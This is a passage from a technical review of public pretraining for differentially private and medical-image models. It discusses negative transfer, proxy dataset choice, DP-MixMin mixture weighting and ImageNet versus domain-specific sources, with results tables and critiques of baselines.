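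Their gradient subspace distance (GSD) again ranked the proxies in nearly the right order within each row, but it did not indicate whether a proxy would help or hurt. CIFAR-100 raised the transformer's lesion AUC by 3.4 points at a distance of 0.97, while KagChest lowered DenseNet121's X-ray AUC by 0.07 at a distance of 0.37.

### Are gaps this small real?

Gu and colleagues again report only one AUC per setting. Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of the likely spread. They trained a small network from scratch for each of the 14 findings in the same X-ray collection, and repeated each run three to five times with new random seeds and data splits. At ε = 2, the standard deviation of the AUC ranged from 0.3 points for infiltration to 5 points for hernia, which appears in only 227 images. If the errors in the 14 AUCs were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about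 0.5 points, and the difference between two such averages about 0.7.

With that much variation, the vision transformer's 0.09-point loss on X-rays is uninformative, and the half-point losses on skin lesions are only slightly more informative. Detecting a half-point gap with 80% probability would take about 15 pairs of runs, and detecting a 0.09-point gap would take nearly 500. Gu and colleagues' results may vary less, since their runs start from the same downloaded weights. For such comparisons, Bao and Bindschaedler recommend paired t-tests, which check whether the average difference between matched runs is large relative to its spread. They also note that a pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD as without privacy, which helps explain why researchers often do only a single run.

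Five of the six CIFAR-100 results were worse than their baselines, which is slight evidence of harm. If the photographs had no effect and each result were equally likely to be better or worse than its baseline, at least five of the six would be worse about 11% of the time.

### Choosing a valley

Ganesh and colleagues suggest why pretraining matters so much more when training is private. They picture a neural network's loss as a landscape with many valleys, some deeper than others. Training must first enter a good valley and then descend to its bottom. The gradient that points towards the right valley may be small, so privacy noise can easily send the model into a worse one. Pretraining on public data can select a valley without this noise, even if the data are too scarce or too different from the private data to locate the valley's lowest point.

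They prove that such problems exist by constructing one. For a whole number p, the model has a first block θ₁ of p⁴ parameters and a second block θ₂ of p parameters, and the loss is

L₁(θ₁) + p × q(θ₁) × L₂(θ₂).

L₁ and L₂ each measure how far a block is from an unknown average, much like the blood-marker problem. The factor q is a switch. It equals 0 when θ₁ is far from a certain region and 1 inside it, so θ₂ makes no difference to the loss until θ₁ has reached the region. Leaving out constants, the error in estimating an average of D numbers from n private examples is

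D / (ε²n²) + 1/n,

and without privacy it is just 1/n. Take p = 100, ε = 1, 10,000 private examples and 100 public ones. The first block then has 100 million parameters and the second has 100.

| Training data | Error in first block | Error in second block, multiplied by p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private only | about 1 | about 0.01 |
| Public only | about 0.01 | about 1 |
| Public, then private | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |

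(The private-only entry for the second block assumes that θ₁ is already in the region, but private data alone would not get it there.) Training on either dataset alone leaves an error of about 1, and training on the two in sequence leaves about 0.02.

In the mismatched version of the theorem, the public examples have zeros in place of all the data for the second block, so no amount of public data can solve the private task alone. The public examples still locate the first block as well as before, and pretraining on them followed by DP-SGD still succeeds. In this construction, private training needs public data to reach a small error, and mismatched public data is enough.

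Whether public pretraining is necessary depends on the number of private examples. By the formula above, 100,000 private examples would reduce the first block's error to about 0.01 with no public data. Ganesh and colleagues prefer to say that a little public data greatly reduces the private data needed. The mismatch is also convenient, because the public data have the correct average for the first block and pretraining never changes the second block, where they are wrong. The theorem does not cover a proxy with the wrong average for the first block, which could lead the model to the wrong place.

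Their experiments support the claim that early steps are the most sensitive to noise. They trained a small network privately on CIFAR-10 and split a fixed number of noiseless passes over public images between the periods before and after private training. Accuracy was highest when all the public passes came before. In a second test, which used no public data, they gave either the first or the last pass over the private data a larger share of the privacy budget. At ε = 8, accuracy was 54.0% when they favoured the first pass and 52.0% when they favoured the last. At ε = 1, the difference was only 0.4 points, about the size of the spread between runs.

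They also trained speech-recognition models on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. A model pretrained on 10% of the data and fine-tuned privately on the rest ended up in the same valley as a model trained on all the data without privacy. A hill separated both from the model trained privately from scratch. The public and private data came from the same collection, so this test doesn't measure the effect of mismatch. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the mismatched public images came from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes.

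### The objection to the usual benchmarks

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, argue that researchers generally test public pretraining on pairs of datasets that are too similar. Every class in CIFAR-10 has an identical label in ImageNet, and both datasets consist of photographs from the internet. A network pretrained on ImageNet can already recognise a cat, so fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10 mostly teaches it to handle smaller images. Two of the studies they discuss pretrained on JFT, Google's unpublished collection of four billion images, and treated ImageNet as the private data, even though anyone can request ImageNet and hardly anyone can obtain JFT.

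They use zero-shot accuracy, a model's accuracy without training on the task, to show how little a pretrained model has left to learn on such benchmarks. CLIP, which matches images to captions, reaches 96.2% zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10, a few points below the best results from training on that dataset. Zero-shot classification uses none of the private data, so its ε is 0. On PatchCamelyon, a medical dataset with two classes, a similar model scored 59.6%.

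Methods are also hard to compare. The public data in studies of private training on CIFAR-10 has included CIFAR-100, ImageNet with and without labels, 2,000 random ImageNet images, and, in one case, a single 600-by-225-pixel image. An improvement from one study to the next may come from a better proxy, a better private algorithm, or both.

The objection matters for negative transfer because similar public and private datasets are the least likely to show it. Tramèr and colleagues discuss a later study that pretrained on ImageNet and JFT and fine-tuned privately on two chest X-ray datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Its results came close to the best non-private ones, which suggests that web photographs can help with medical images. But the study did not include a model trained privately from scratch, so it is unclear whether the photographs helped, or by how much. Similarly, the second-phase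 experiments of Gu and colleagues did not test what the downloaded weights contributed.

Tramèr and colleagues object mainly on grounds of privacy rather than accuracy. Data on the public web can still be sensitive, and differential privacy in fine-tuning does nothing to protect it. GPT-2, for example, memorised one man's telephone number and address from its pretraining data.

### A shared structure with an unrelated target

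In *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied tasks on which a publicly trained model does badly. They used a CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion captioned images from the web. The task in PatchCamelyon is to detect whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. In fMoW and RESISC45, it is to identify the type of place shown in a satellite image, from 62 and 45 types respectively. The table gives accuracy without privacy, in per cent. Linear probing freezes the pretrained network and trains only a linear classifier on its features.

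| Method | PatchCamelyon | fMoW | RESISC45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 51.2 | 1.6 | 56.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 78.2 | 19.7 | 41.9 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 82.5 | 58.2 | 93.6 |
| Linear probing | 83.5 | 42.1 | 91.7 |

The pretrained features beat private training from scratch on all three datasets at every ε from 0.3 to 5, by up to 67 percentage points. Linear probing was more accurate than fine-tuning all layers, by more than 50 points on RESISC45. With features from a smaller pretraining set of 14 million images, linear probing was somewhat less accurate but still beat training from scratch, which is a case of lost benefit.

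This is good evidence that a public model can be useless on a task and still have useful features. The largest gains are probably inflated, though, because Thaker and colleagues used batches of 32 images throughout, and private training usually needs far larger ones to keep the noise down. Small batches hurt training from scratch and full fine-tuning more than linear probing, which has few parameters to add noise to. The satellite images are also less out of distribution than they seem, since the 0.03% of LAION-2B that is satellite imagery amounts to about 600,000 images. On PatchCamelyon, the only medical task of the three, the gain from linear probing was at most 4 points.

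Their theory explains how public tasks can help with a private task that resembles none of them. Every task is a linear regression with d inputs, and its list of d true weights is

w = Bα.

All tasks share B, a d × k matrix with k much smaller than d, but each task has its own vector α of k numbers. The private task's α may be unrelated to those of the public tasks, so a model trained on the public tasks may predict the private labels no better than chance. If the public tasks are varied enough to cover all k directions, however, the engineer can learn B from them. The engineer can then use B to reduce each private input to k numbers and fit only the k entries of α under differential privacy.

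With no constants or logarithms, and true weights of length 1, the excess error of this method is about

k/n + k²/(n²ε²) + γ²,

where n is the number of private examples and γ is the sine of the largest angle between the true subspace and the estimated one. Private regression on all d inputs has an error of about d/n + d²/(n²ε²). Let d = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 1. With 5,000 private examples, regression on all inputs has an error of 0.24 and the method with public data has 0.002 + γ². The public data help as long as the angle is below about 29°. With 100,000 private examples the two errors are 0.0101 and 0.0001 + γ², and the angle has to be below about 6°. A proxy with an angle of 15° would help the first hospital and harm the second.

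The γ² term is a permanent error, like the one caused by frozen features in the deep linear network. Thaker and colleagues prove that no private algorithm confined to the estimated subspace can avoid it on every problem. An algorithm that could leave the subspace might avoid the error, but it would have to add noise in more directions. Their guarantee also requires on the order of dk²/γ² public examples, which is about ten million for an angle of 6° in this example.

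### Rotated features

In Thaker and colleagues' model, the private task needs the same features as the public tasks. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse the case where the features change. Each input has two patches. One contains a vector, u₁ or u₂, that identifies the input's class, and the other contains only random noise. A small convolutional network learns these vectors in ordinary training and is then fine-tuned with DP-SGD on data in which the vectors are rotated by an angle θ.

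The bound they prove on the loss after T private steps has three parts:

- the loss at the start of fine-tuning, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with T;
- an error from the finite number of examples;
- an error from the privacy noise, which for a fixed privacy budget grows roughly with the square root of T.

Pretraining affects the first part. A model that starts with a low loss can stop earlier, before the third part has grown. The rotation raises the starting loss because it scales the match between the network's weights and the correct class by cos θ. One of the two classes also turns towards the other class's vector, so the wrong output grows in proportion to sin θ.

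Pretraining can do worse than training from scratch if the pretrained network's starting loss exceeds that of a randomly initialised one. Suppose the unrotated pretrained network gives the correct class an output of 4 and the wrong class 0, and the noise patch contributes nothing. Xu and Chen's formula then gives a starting loss of 0.02 at θ = 0, 0.38 at 45° and 0.90 at 60°. A network that guesses between two classes has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the start is worse than random beyond about 55°. A more confident pretrained network reaches that point at a smaller angle. Their result is an upper bound, so it allows for harm without proving it. Enough private steps would also overcome any bad start, but they would add more noise.

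They also pretrained networks on upright images, then privately fine-tuned them on rotated images at ε = 3. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Rotation of the private images | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99 | 97 | 94 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 70 | 59 | 51 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91 | 66 | 43 | 37 |

Accuracy falls as the theory predicts, but rotating an image by 45° does not rotate its feature vector by 45°, so the angles in the two analyses are not comparable. The experiment also lacks the baseline needed to test the theory, a network trained privately from scratch on the rotated images. Elsewhere in the paper, a small network trained from scratch at the same ε reached 58% on upright CIFAR-10 images, higher than the pretrained network's accuracy at 45° or 67.5°. However, the small network was trained on the full CIFAR-10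 training set, while the fine-tuning runs used only part of the much smaller test set. The gap may therefore come from the number of private images rather than from harmful pretraining.

### Learning the mixture of public sources

With several public sources, a hospital can try to give the poor ones little or no weight. The simplest approach is to pretrain on many different mixtures and keep the best, but each trial takes a lot of compute and uses private data. DP-MixMin, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, learns the weights without pretraining on any mixture first.

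The method first trains one small model on each public source. Call the models f₁ to f_k, and the weights of the sources λ₁ to λ_k, which are at least zero and add up to 1. It then looks for the weights that minimise the average over the private examples (x, y) of

L(λ₁f₁(x) + … + λ_k f_k(x), y),

where L is the loss for a prediction and a true label. The weighted average of the models stands in for a model trained on the mixture. Suppose the best model for one source gives an X-ray an 80% chance of a positive label and the best model for another gives it 20%. For a mixture with three parts of the first source to one of the second, the right answer for that X-ray is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. The argument assumes that all the sources have the same distribution of inputs and that each small model is close to the best possible one. In practice the second assumption seems not to matter much,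 since small models trained for one pass over the data gave nearly the same final result as those trained for four.

This objective is convex in the weights, which makes it easy to optimize. With 14 sources there are only 14 weights to learn, so DP-SGD adds noise to 14 gradient entries per step, compared with millions for a whole network. In the paper's theory, the privacy loss needed to reach a fixed error grows at most with the square root of the number of sources, while for a search over random mixtures it can grow linearly.

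Chen and colleagues divide the private data in two. In the X-ray experiments, they use 10% of the training images to learn the mixture weights and the other 90% to fine-tune the pretrained network. Each step has a budget of ε = 1. No image is used in both, so the total is also ε = 1 rather than 2. Choosing the mixture this way leaves 10% fewer images for fine-tuning.

The private data were again ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the public sources were the 14 CheXpert labels. A randomly initialised ResNet-18 learned to predict the weighted sum of the labels, so an X-ray with two findings weighted 0.5 and 0.2 had a target of 0.7. The table gives the macro AUC, the unweighted average over the 14 NIH findings, as a percentage.

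| Pretraining on CheXpert | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| Equal weights | 67.0 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| Best of several random mixtures | 66.7 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| Weights learned by DP-MixMin | 70.7 | 71.9 | 72.9 |

Learned weights raised AUC by 3.7 points over equal weights at ε = 1. With MIMIC-CXR as the public data, the gains were 2.4 to 3.3 points. Much of the improvement comes from a few radiological findings. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), AUC at ε = 1 rose from 66.9% without pretraining to 71.0% with equal weights and 87.2% with learned weights. CheXpert has a label for exactly that condition.

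Chen and colleagues trained a separate network for each finding, each with its own budget, so a hospital that released all 14 networks at ε = 1 would have a total ε of up to 14 under the simplest accounting. They also tuned the step size and other settings once, on a network pretrained on CheXpert, and reused them everywhere. The networks without pretraining therefore had settings chosen for pretrained ones, which may exaggerate every gain from public data.

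### Findings for which equal weighting did harm

Pretraining with equal weights helped on average, but in Chen and colleagues' appendix it did worse than no pretraining in 15 of 84 comparisons (14 findings, two public collections and three privacy budgets). All 15 involve the four findings in the next table, which gives the change in AUC, in points, from no pretraining to pretraining with equal weights.

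| Finding | Private images with it | Public data | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infiltration | 19,894 | CheXpert | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Infiltration | 19,894 | MIMIC-CXR | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Nodule | 6,331 | CheXpert | −1.3 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Nodule | 6,331 | MIMIC-CXR | −1.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Fibrosis | 1,686 | CheXpert | +3.1 | +2.9 | +0.5 |
| Fibrosis | 1,686 | MIMIC-CXR | +3.6 | +2.6 | −1.6 |
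| Hernia | 227 | CheXpert | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Hernia | 227 | MIMIC-CXR | −2.2 | −1.5 | −1.0 |

Most of these losses are no larger than the standard deviation between runs. For hernia, the AUC at ε = 1 was 51.7% without pretraining and about 50% with it, so neither network had learned to detect the condition. The clearest loss was for infiltration at ε = 5 with CheXpert, where the AUC fell from 68.0% to 67.2%. The standard deviations were 0.2 and 0.3 points, so the drop is about four or five times its standard error. With 84 comparisons, one or two such results could still be due to chance.

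The pattern looks more convincing than any single number. The four findings have no exact counterpart among the public labels, and the seven findings that have one all gained from equal weighting at every budget. For infiltration and fibrosis, the benefit shrank or turned into harm as ε rose. A larger budget improves the baseline, as extra target labels did in Wang and colleagues' experiments with office photographs.

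Learned weights removed most of the harm. DP-MixMin did worse than no pretraining in three of the 84 comparisons, by at most 1.2 points and never by clearly more than the spread between runs. It cannot rule out harm, because its weights must add up to 1 and so it always pretrains on something. If all 14 sources were bad for a finding, it would choose the least bad mixture, and a hospital would still have to train a network without pretraining to discover the harm. Learned weights also did not always beat equal ones. For pneumonia at ε = 2, with CheXpert, they gave 62.6%, compared with 66.0% for equal weights.

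### Email and mathematical text

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on the Enron corpus, about 80,000 emails sent by 148 people at the energy company. The privacy guarantee here covers everything one person wrote, not just a single email, so it requires much more noise. The public data were 16 parts of the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. The researchers pretrained a 355-million-parameter language model from random weights, then fine-tuned only its last two layers and output layer.

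Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 17 means the model is as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. At ε = 1, with 30% of the people set aside to learn the weights, the learned weights gave a perplexity of 16.78, about 16% lower than the 19.88 from equal weights. With 10% set aside, perplexity rose to 17.97 and its standard deviation rose from 0.55 to 2.72, so the mixture was much less reliable. Even with fewer people left for fine-tuning, the better mixture lowered perplexity more than the extra private data would have.

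On OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, learned weights gave 12.22 at ε = 1, against 14.05 for equal weights. The equal-weights result barely changed with a larger privacy budget, reaching only 14.02 at ε = 5, so privacy noise was not the main limit on that model. Most of its layers stayed frozen after pretraining, and a poor mixture probably left errors in them that fine-tuning the last layers could not correct.

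Neither text experiment includes a model without pretraining, so the differences measure how much benefit equal weighting lost, but not whether any source did harm. A from-scratch baseline would have to train every layer privately, because fine-tuning only the last layers on top of random ones would be too weak a baseline.

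## ImageNet photographs as pretraining data

ImageNet is the usual proxy dataset in computer vision. The standard version has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, over 100 of which are dog breeds, and anyone can download networks already trained on it. Gu and colleagues started their private X-ray models from such networks. Training from scratch on the target data works much better without privacy noise, so ImageNet has less room to help in that setting. Researchers still disagree about how much it helps with medical images.

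### Retinal photographs and chest X-rays in 2019

By 2019, medical-imaging groups routinely fine-tuned ImageNet networks on their own scans, but few had checked how much the ImageNet weights contributed. *Transfusion* (Raghu et al., 2019) compared ImageNet weights with random initialization on two large tasks. One was detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from about 250,000 training photographs of the back of the eye. The other was detecting five conditions in the 223,000 chest X-rays of CheXpert. There was good reason to expect a mismatch, because an ImageNet photograph usually has one clear subject, whereas the signs of retinopathy can be a few small red dots in a large image.

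They trained two standard ImageNet networks and a family of simpler ones they called CBR, each with three runs from random weights and three from ImageNet weights. These are the AUCs on the retinal task, in per cent:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | From scratch | From ImageNet weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 23.6 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
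| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 |

ImageNet weights added at most 0.3 points. A network with a twentieth of ResNet50's parameters came within a point of it.

The chest X-ray results varied more. Raghu and colleagues compared ImageNet weights with random ones for five networks on five conditions, and the ImageNet weights did worse in nine of the 25 comparisons. Averaged over the networks, ImageNet weights raised the AUC for oedema by 2.8 points and lowered it for consolidation by 1.1. The largest loss was for consolidation with CBR-LargeT, where the AUC fell from 88.1% to 86.2%. The AUC varied by well under a point between runs, so this loss may be real, but the evidence is only suggestive because there were 25 comparisons and three runs per setting. Raghu and colleagues also describe transfer as slightly worse for cardiomegaly,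 although it helped four of the five networks in their results.

The experiments used standard settings throughout, without tuning them for each network. The baseline is therefore not as carefully tuned as a strict test of negative transfer requires, though the pretrained networks were not tuned either.

### Weight scale and reused features

ImageNet weights mattered more when Raghu and colleagues cut the number of retinal photographs. They also tested how much of the benefit came from learned features and how much from the size of the weights. For each layer, they drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the ImageNet weights, which kept the scale but destroyed every feature. Scale matters because a layer with weights that are too large or too small distorts the signals passing through it, and training has to correct this before the network can learn much else. The table gives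 ResNet50's AUC in per cent.

| Retinal training images | Random weights | Random weights with ImageNet scale | ImageNet weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 92.2 | not reported | 94.6 |
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

Scale alone accounted for 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained with 10,000 images, and for half the gain with 50,000. With 100,000 images there was almost no gain. Scale also made training converge much faster at full size, though final accuracy hardly changed.

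Part of the gain from ImageNet weights on small datasets comes from using a network that is too large. With 5,000 images, ImageNet weights raised ResNet50 by 2.4 points, but the smaller CBR-LargeT reached 93.6% from scratch, 1.4 points above ResNet50 from scratch. ImageNet weights added only 0.3 points to CBR-LargeT. A hospital with 5,000 photographs could get more than half of ResNet50's gain from ImageNet weights by training a smaller network from scratch.

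Feature reuse seemed to be confined to the lowest layers, which detect edges and simple textures. When Raghu and colleagues copied the ImageNet weights into only some layers of ResNet50, the first layer gave the largest single increase in training speed. Gabor filters, striped patterns computed from a formula that respond to edges at a particular angle, worked just as well in that layer. Pink noise similarly worked in place of real photographs for DP-KFC, the preconditioner tested on tissue images.

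The explanation based on scale may not apply to other kinds of model. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026) reports the same test on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and found that random weights with matched statistics did not reproduce the gain from ImageNet. The study also found that how far a block of the network moved during fine-tuning did not predict its importance, which was tested by restoring individual blocks to their earlier weights. Inferring reuse from how little a layer changes, as Raghu and colleagues partly did, is therefore risky, although their weight-copying experiment does not depend on that inference.

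### Why newer comparisons find larger gains

Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, found far larger gains, also on retinal images. They compared 12 or 13 network configurations on each of four tasks, with datasets of 2,264 to 143,669 images. On average, pretrained networks were 5 to 18 percentage points more accurate than networks trained from scratch. The 18-point gain was on a dataset with over 110,000 images, a size at which Raghu and colleagues had found almost no benefit.

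Some of the contradiction comes from the choice of measure. On retinal cross-sections (OCT scans), pretraining raised average accuracy from 91.8% to 96.9%, but AUC only from 99.2% to 99.9%. A model can rank nearly all cases correctly and still put many of them on the wrong side of its decision threshold, so accuracy has more room to improve.

The networks differ too. Isztl and colleagues mostly used transformers, which build in fewer assumptions about image structure than convolutional networks do. On the smallest dataset, used for grading macular oedema, ImageNet weights raised the accuracy of the transformer SwinV2-tiny from 79.0% to 99.2%, while the convolutional ConvNeXtV2-tiny gained only 4.2 points. The averages also compare different sets of networks, since only four architectures had a version trained from scratch. Each result is the best validation accuracy over 100 epochs, from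 a single random seed.

They also tested RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal images. It had 303 million parameters, about ten times as many as the best ImageNet networks, but came first on only one of the four tasks, grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy, with an accuracy of 71.2%. On the other three, the better-matched pretraining data gave no advantage over photographs.

### Other medical images as the source

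*From pre-training to downstream performance* (Krones, 2026) varied the source more systematically, with the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection as the target. A small vision transformer first had 1,000 epochs of self-supervised training on 100,000 unlabelled images from one source, learning to fill in or repair parts of the images. It was then fine-tuned on 75,312 labelled X-rays for 30 epochs, with five seeds. The table gives the average AUC over 14 findings, in per cent.

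| Self-supervised source | Starting from random weights | Starting from ImageNet weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.81 | 77.80 |
| The same NIH X-rays | 80.20 | 81.06 |
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays | 79.70 | 80.36 |
| Retinal OCT scans | 77.44 | 77.29 |
| Chest CT scans | 75.65 | 76.05 |

An extra stage on chest CT scans lowered the AUC of the ImageNet network by 1.75 points. This is lost benefit rather than negative transfer, because the result is still 11 points above training from scratch. Krones suggests that the network forgot what it had learned from ImageNet, which would explain why, after 1,000 epochs on CT or retinal scans, it made almost no difference whether the network had started from ImageNet or from random weights. CT scans show the same organs as chest X-rays but were a worse source than retinal scans, so a shared subject does not reliably indicate a good proxy.

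How the network learns from the source can matter more than the choice of source. When the transformer started from random weights and trained on the labels of the MIMIC-CXR X-rays instead of using self-supervision, it reached only 72.34%, 7.4 points lower than with self-supervision on the same source. That difference is larger than the difference between any two self-supervised sources in either column.

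The transformer's 64.81% baseline is probably too weak. Krones treated fine-tuning as a brief adjustment and stopped after 30 epochs, but notes that other researchers trained for 200. A short schedule suits a pretrained network better than one trained from scratch. A ResNet50 trained from scratch for the same 30 epochs reached 75.05%, almost as high as the transformer pretrained on CT scans. ImageNet weights raised the ResNet50 to 80.28%, a gain of 5 points, compared with 13 for the transformer.

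Evidence on radiology images as a replacement for ImageNet is mixed. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) recounts that RadImageNet, a set of weights trained on radiology images, improved on ImageNet in several small medical tasks, but that a later analysis found ImageNet could match or beat radiology-specific weights. For generating brain scans, *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* reports that starting directly from ImageNet gave the best gFID (a distance between generated and real images), 40.2. Adding a stage on a radiology collection between ImageNet and the target worsened it to 75.4, and even a stage on single-channel versions of the target scans worsened it to 50.9.

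By contrast, *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) continued pretraining existing models on as few as 30,000 chest X-rays from the hospital where they would be used. The resulting models outperformed publicly available ones. The two results are compatible if an extra pretraining stage helps when its images come from the same scanners and patients as the target data, but otherwise mostly overwrites useful features. Krones's table is consistent with this explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly.

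### General self-supervised vision models

Models can also be pretrained on larger collections of ordinary photographs. Meta trained its self-supervised models DINOv2 and DINOv3 this way, using 1.7 billion images for DINOv3. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compared both with standard ImageNet weights on seven chest X-ray datasets, with 816,183 images in total. At 512 × 512 pixels, a convolutional network with DINOv3 weights had the highest AUC on all six adult datasets. At 224 × 224, DINOv3 had no consistent advantage over DINOv2.

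The exception was a set of 9,125 children's X-rays, the smallest of the seven. DINOv3 brought no significant benefit there, and ImageNet pretraining did better than both DINO models when used with a transformer at the higher resolution. This is contrary to the usual expectation that a better source matters most when target data is scarce. The children's images may differ too much from the adults' in size and anatomy, but one dataset is not enough to tell. All three sets of starting weights come from photographs, so the comparison shows how much benefit is lost with the weaker ones but not whether any of them harms performance.

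Frozen DINOv3 features gave much more uneven results. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained only a small final part of the model for each task. On NIH chest X-rays, the largest version reached an AUC of 78.7%, ahead of the 77.7% from BiomedCLIP, which was pretrained on medical images from research articles. On slides of lymph-node tissue, DINOv3 did about as well as a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet (84.2%), while a network pretrained on pathology slides reached 96.5%.

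Results on three-dimensional scans depended on the task. For detecting 18 kinds of abnormality in chest CT scans, DINOv3 reached an AUC of 79.8%, compared with 73.1% for CT-CLIP, a model pretrained on CT scans. For outlining organs and tumours, it had the best score on a few tasks, such as the spleen, but on average it scored below networks trained directly on the target scans. For outlining brain tumours, its best Dice score (the overlap between the predicted and true regions, with a maximum of 100) was 66.8, compared with 72.4 for a plain 3D U-Net and 78.9 for the stronger nnU-Net. For tracing neurons in electron-microscope images, DINOv3's error rates were about ten times those of older methods. This is not strictly negative transfer, because the baselines are different networks, but a hospital choosing among these systems to outline brain tumours would do better with one not pretrained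 on photographs. Freezing DINOv3 also prevented the target data from correcting its features, as in the deep linear network. Fine-tuning the whole model might have closed much of the gap.

### Tasks on which scratch training won

*Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 models fine-tuned on 14 tasks with three-dimensional scans, including two controls trained from scratch. The main pretraining source was OpenMind, a collection of about 114,000 three-dimensional head-and-neck scans, so the mismatch should have been smaller than with ImageNet.

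One control, a convolutional network, ranked second of the 23 models for estimating a patient's age from a brain scan and third for estimating the time since a stroke. It ranked ahead of all seven versions of the same network pretrained on the full OpenMind collection. However, it ranked near the bottom for outlining kidneys and brain arteries. A transformer trained from scratch ranked second for predicting survival, ahead of every version of the same transformer pretrained on the full collection.

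These rankings are good evidence that pretraining didn't help on the three tasks, but weaker evidence that it hurt. If pretraining made no difference, a control trained from scratch would still beat seven pretrained versions on about one task in eight. Five tasks that assign one label or number to a whole scan, each tested with two architectures, gave the controls ten chances to win. They would win at least three by luck about 12% of the time. The ranks also don't show the size of the differences, which may be tiny.

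Survival may be a special case because it depends on treatment and events after the scan, which image features cannot capture. Tang and colleagues give this as the reason the best model for brain age ranked only 14th for survival.

### The choice of source and the number of target images

Medical comparisons usually change the source, the network and the training recipe together. Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues, in *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, held the other factors fixed in a study of more than 4,000 trained networks. They pretrained ResNet50 networks on seven collections of captioned images from stock photography, Reddit, Flickr, Wikipedia and general web pages, mostly using about 2.7 million images from each. They used CLIP's method of matching images to captions, then fine-tuned every layer on nine target datasets, with between one image per class and the full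 dataset.

For each target, they measured the spread between sources as

(best accuracy − worst accuracy) / best accuracy.

With one to 20 images per class, the spread was noticeable. With the full datasets, it mostly disappeared. The table shows results with the full data for seven of the nine targets, as accuracy in per cent. (The labels of the other two, satellite and camera-trap images, look swapped in the published results.)

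| Target | Images per class | From scratch | Worst source | Best source | Best minus worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech-101 objects | 30 | 55.3 | 82.4 | 86.9 | 4.5 |
| Textures | 40 | 44.6 | 61.1 | 68.6 | 7.5 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 100 | 68.0 | 83.2 | 87.8 | 4.7 |
| Clip art | 100 | 55.2 | 69.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 |
| Everyday photographs | 350 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 82.9 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 72.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 2.1 |
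| Cassava leaf disease | 3,400 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 0.5 |

The spread between pretraining sources falls from several points to about one or two as the number of target images per class rises into the hundreds. Fine-tuning on enough target data makes all the networks similar, but with few images they have to rely on their pretrained features. Similarly, in Raghu and colleagues' results, the gain from ImageNet fell from 2.4 points at 5,000 images to 0.1 at 100,000.

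Mismatch reduced the benefit of pretraining in an intuitive way, but no source caused negative transfer. Even the worst source raised average accuracy over the nine targets from 65.7% to 79.5%, and the best reached 82.4%. The Wikipedia collection, whose captions mention churches, stations, maps and towns, was usually the worst. Reddit pictures, which include many cats and dogs, did best on the pet breeds. Stock photographs, whose captions often include "pattern" and "texture", did best on textures.

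The gain over training from scratch did not shrink as the spread between sources did. With about 3,400 images per class, the worst source still beat training from scratch by 16.8 points on cassava leaves. This gain is much larger than the retinal results would suggest, and the baseline may be part of the reason. Entezari and colleagues fine-tuned for 128 epochs and chose the best settings for each network by its accuracy on the test set. It is unclear how many settings they tried for the networks trained from scratch, and trying fewer for those than for the pretrained networks would exaggerate the gain.

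They also measured how many poorly labelled images it takes to replace a well-labelled source. Supervised training on ImageNet's 1.2 million images usually beat CLIP-style training on a similar number of web images from LAION. On CIFAR-100, 15 times as much LAION data was enough to overtake ImageNet. On textures, clip art and everyday photographs, matching ImageNet took about 2,000 times as much. On Caltech-101 and the pet breeds, even two billion LAION images were not enough, probably because ImageNet has so many dog breeds and everyday objects.

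### The influence of a source class

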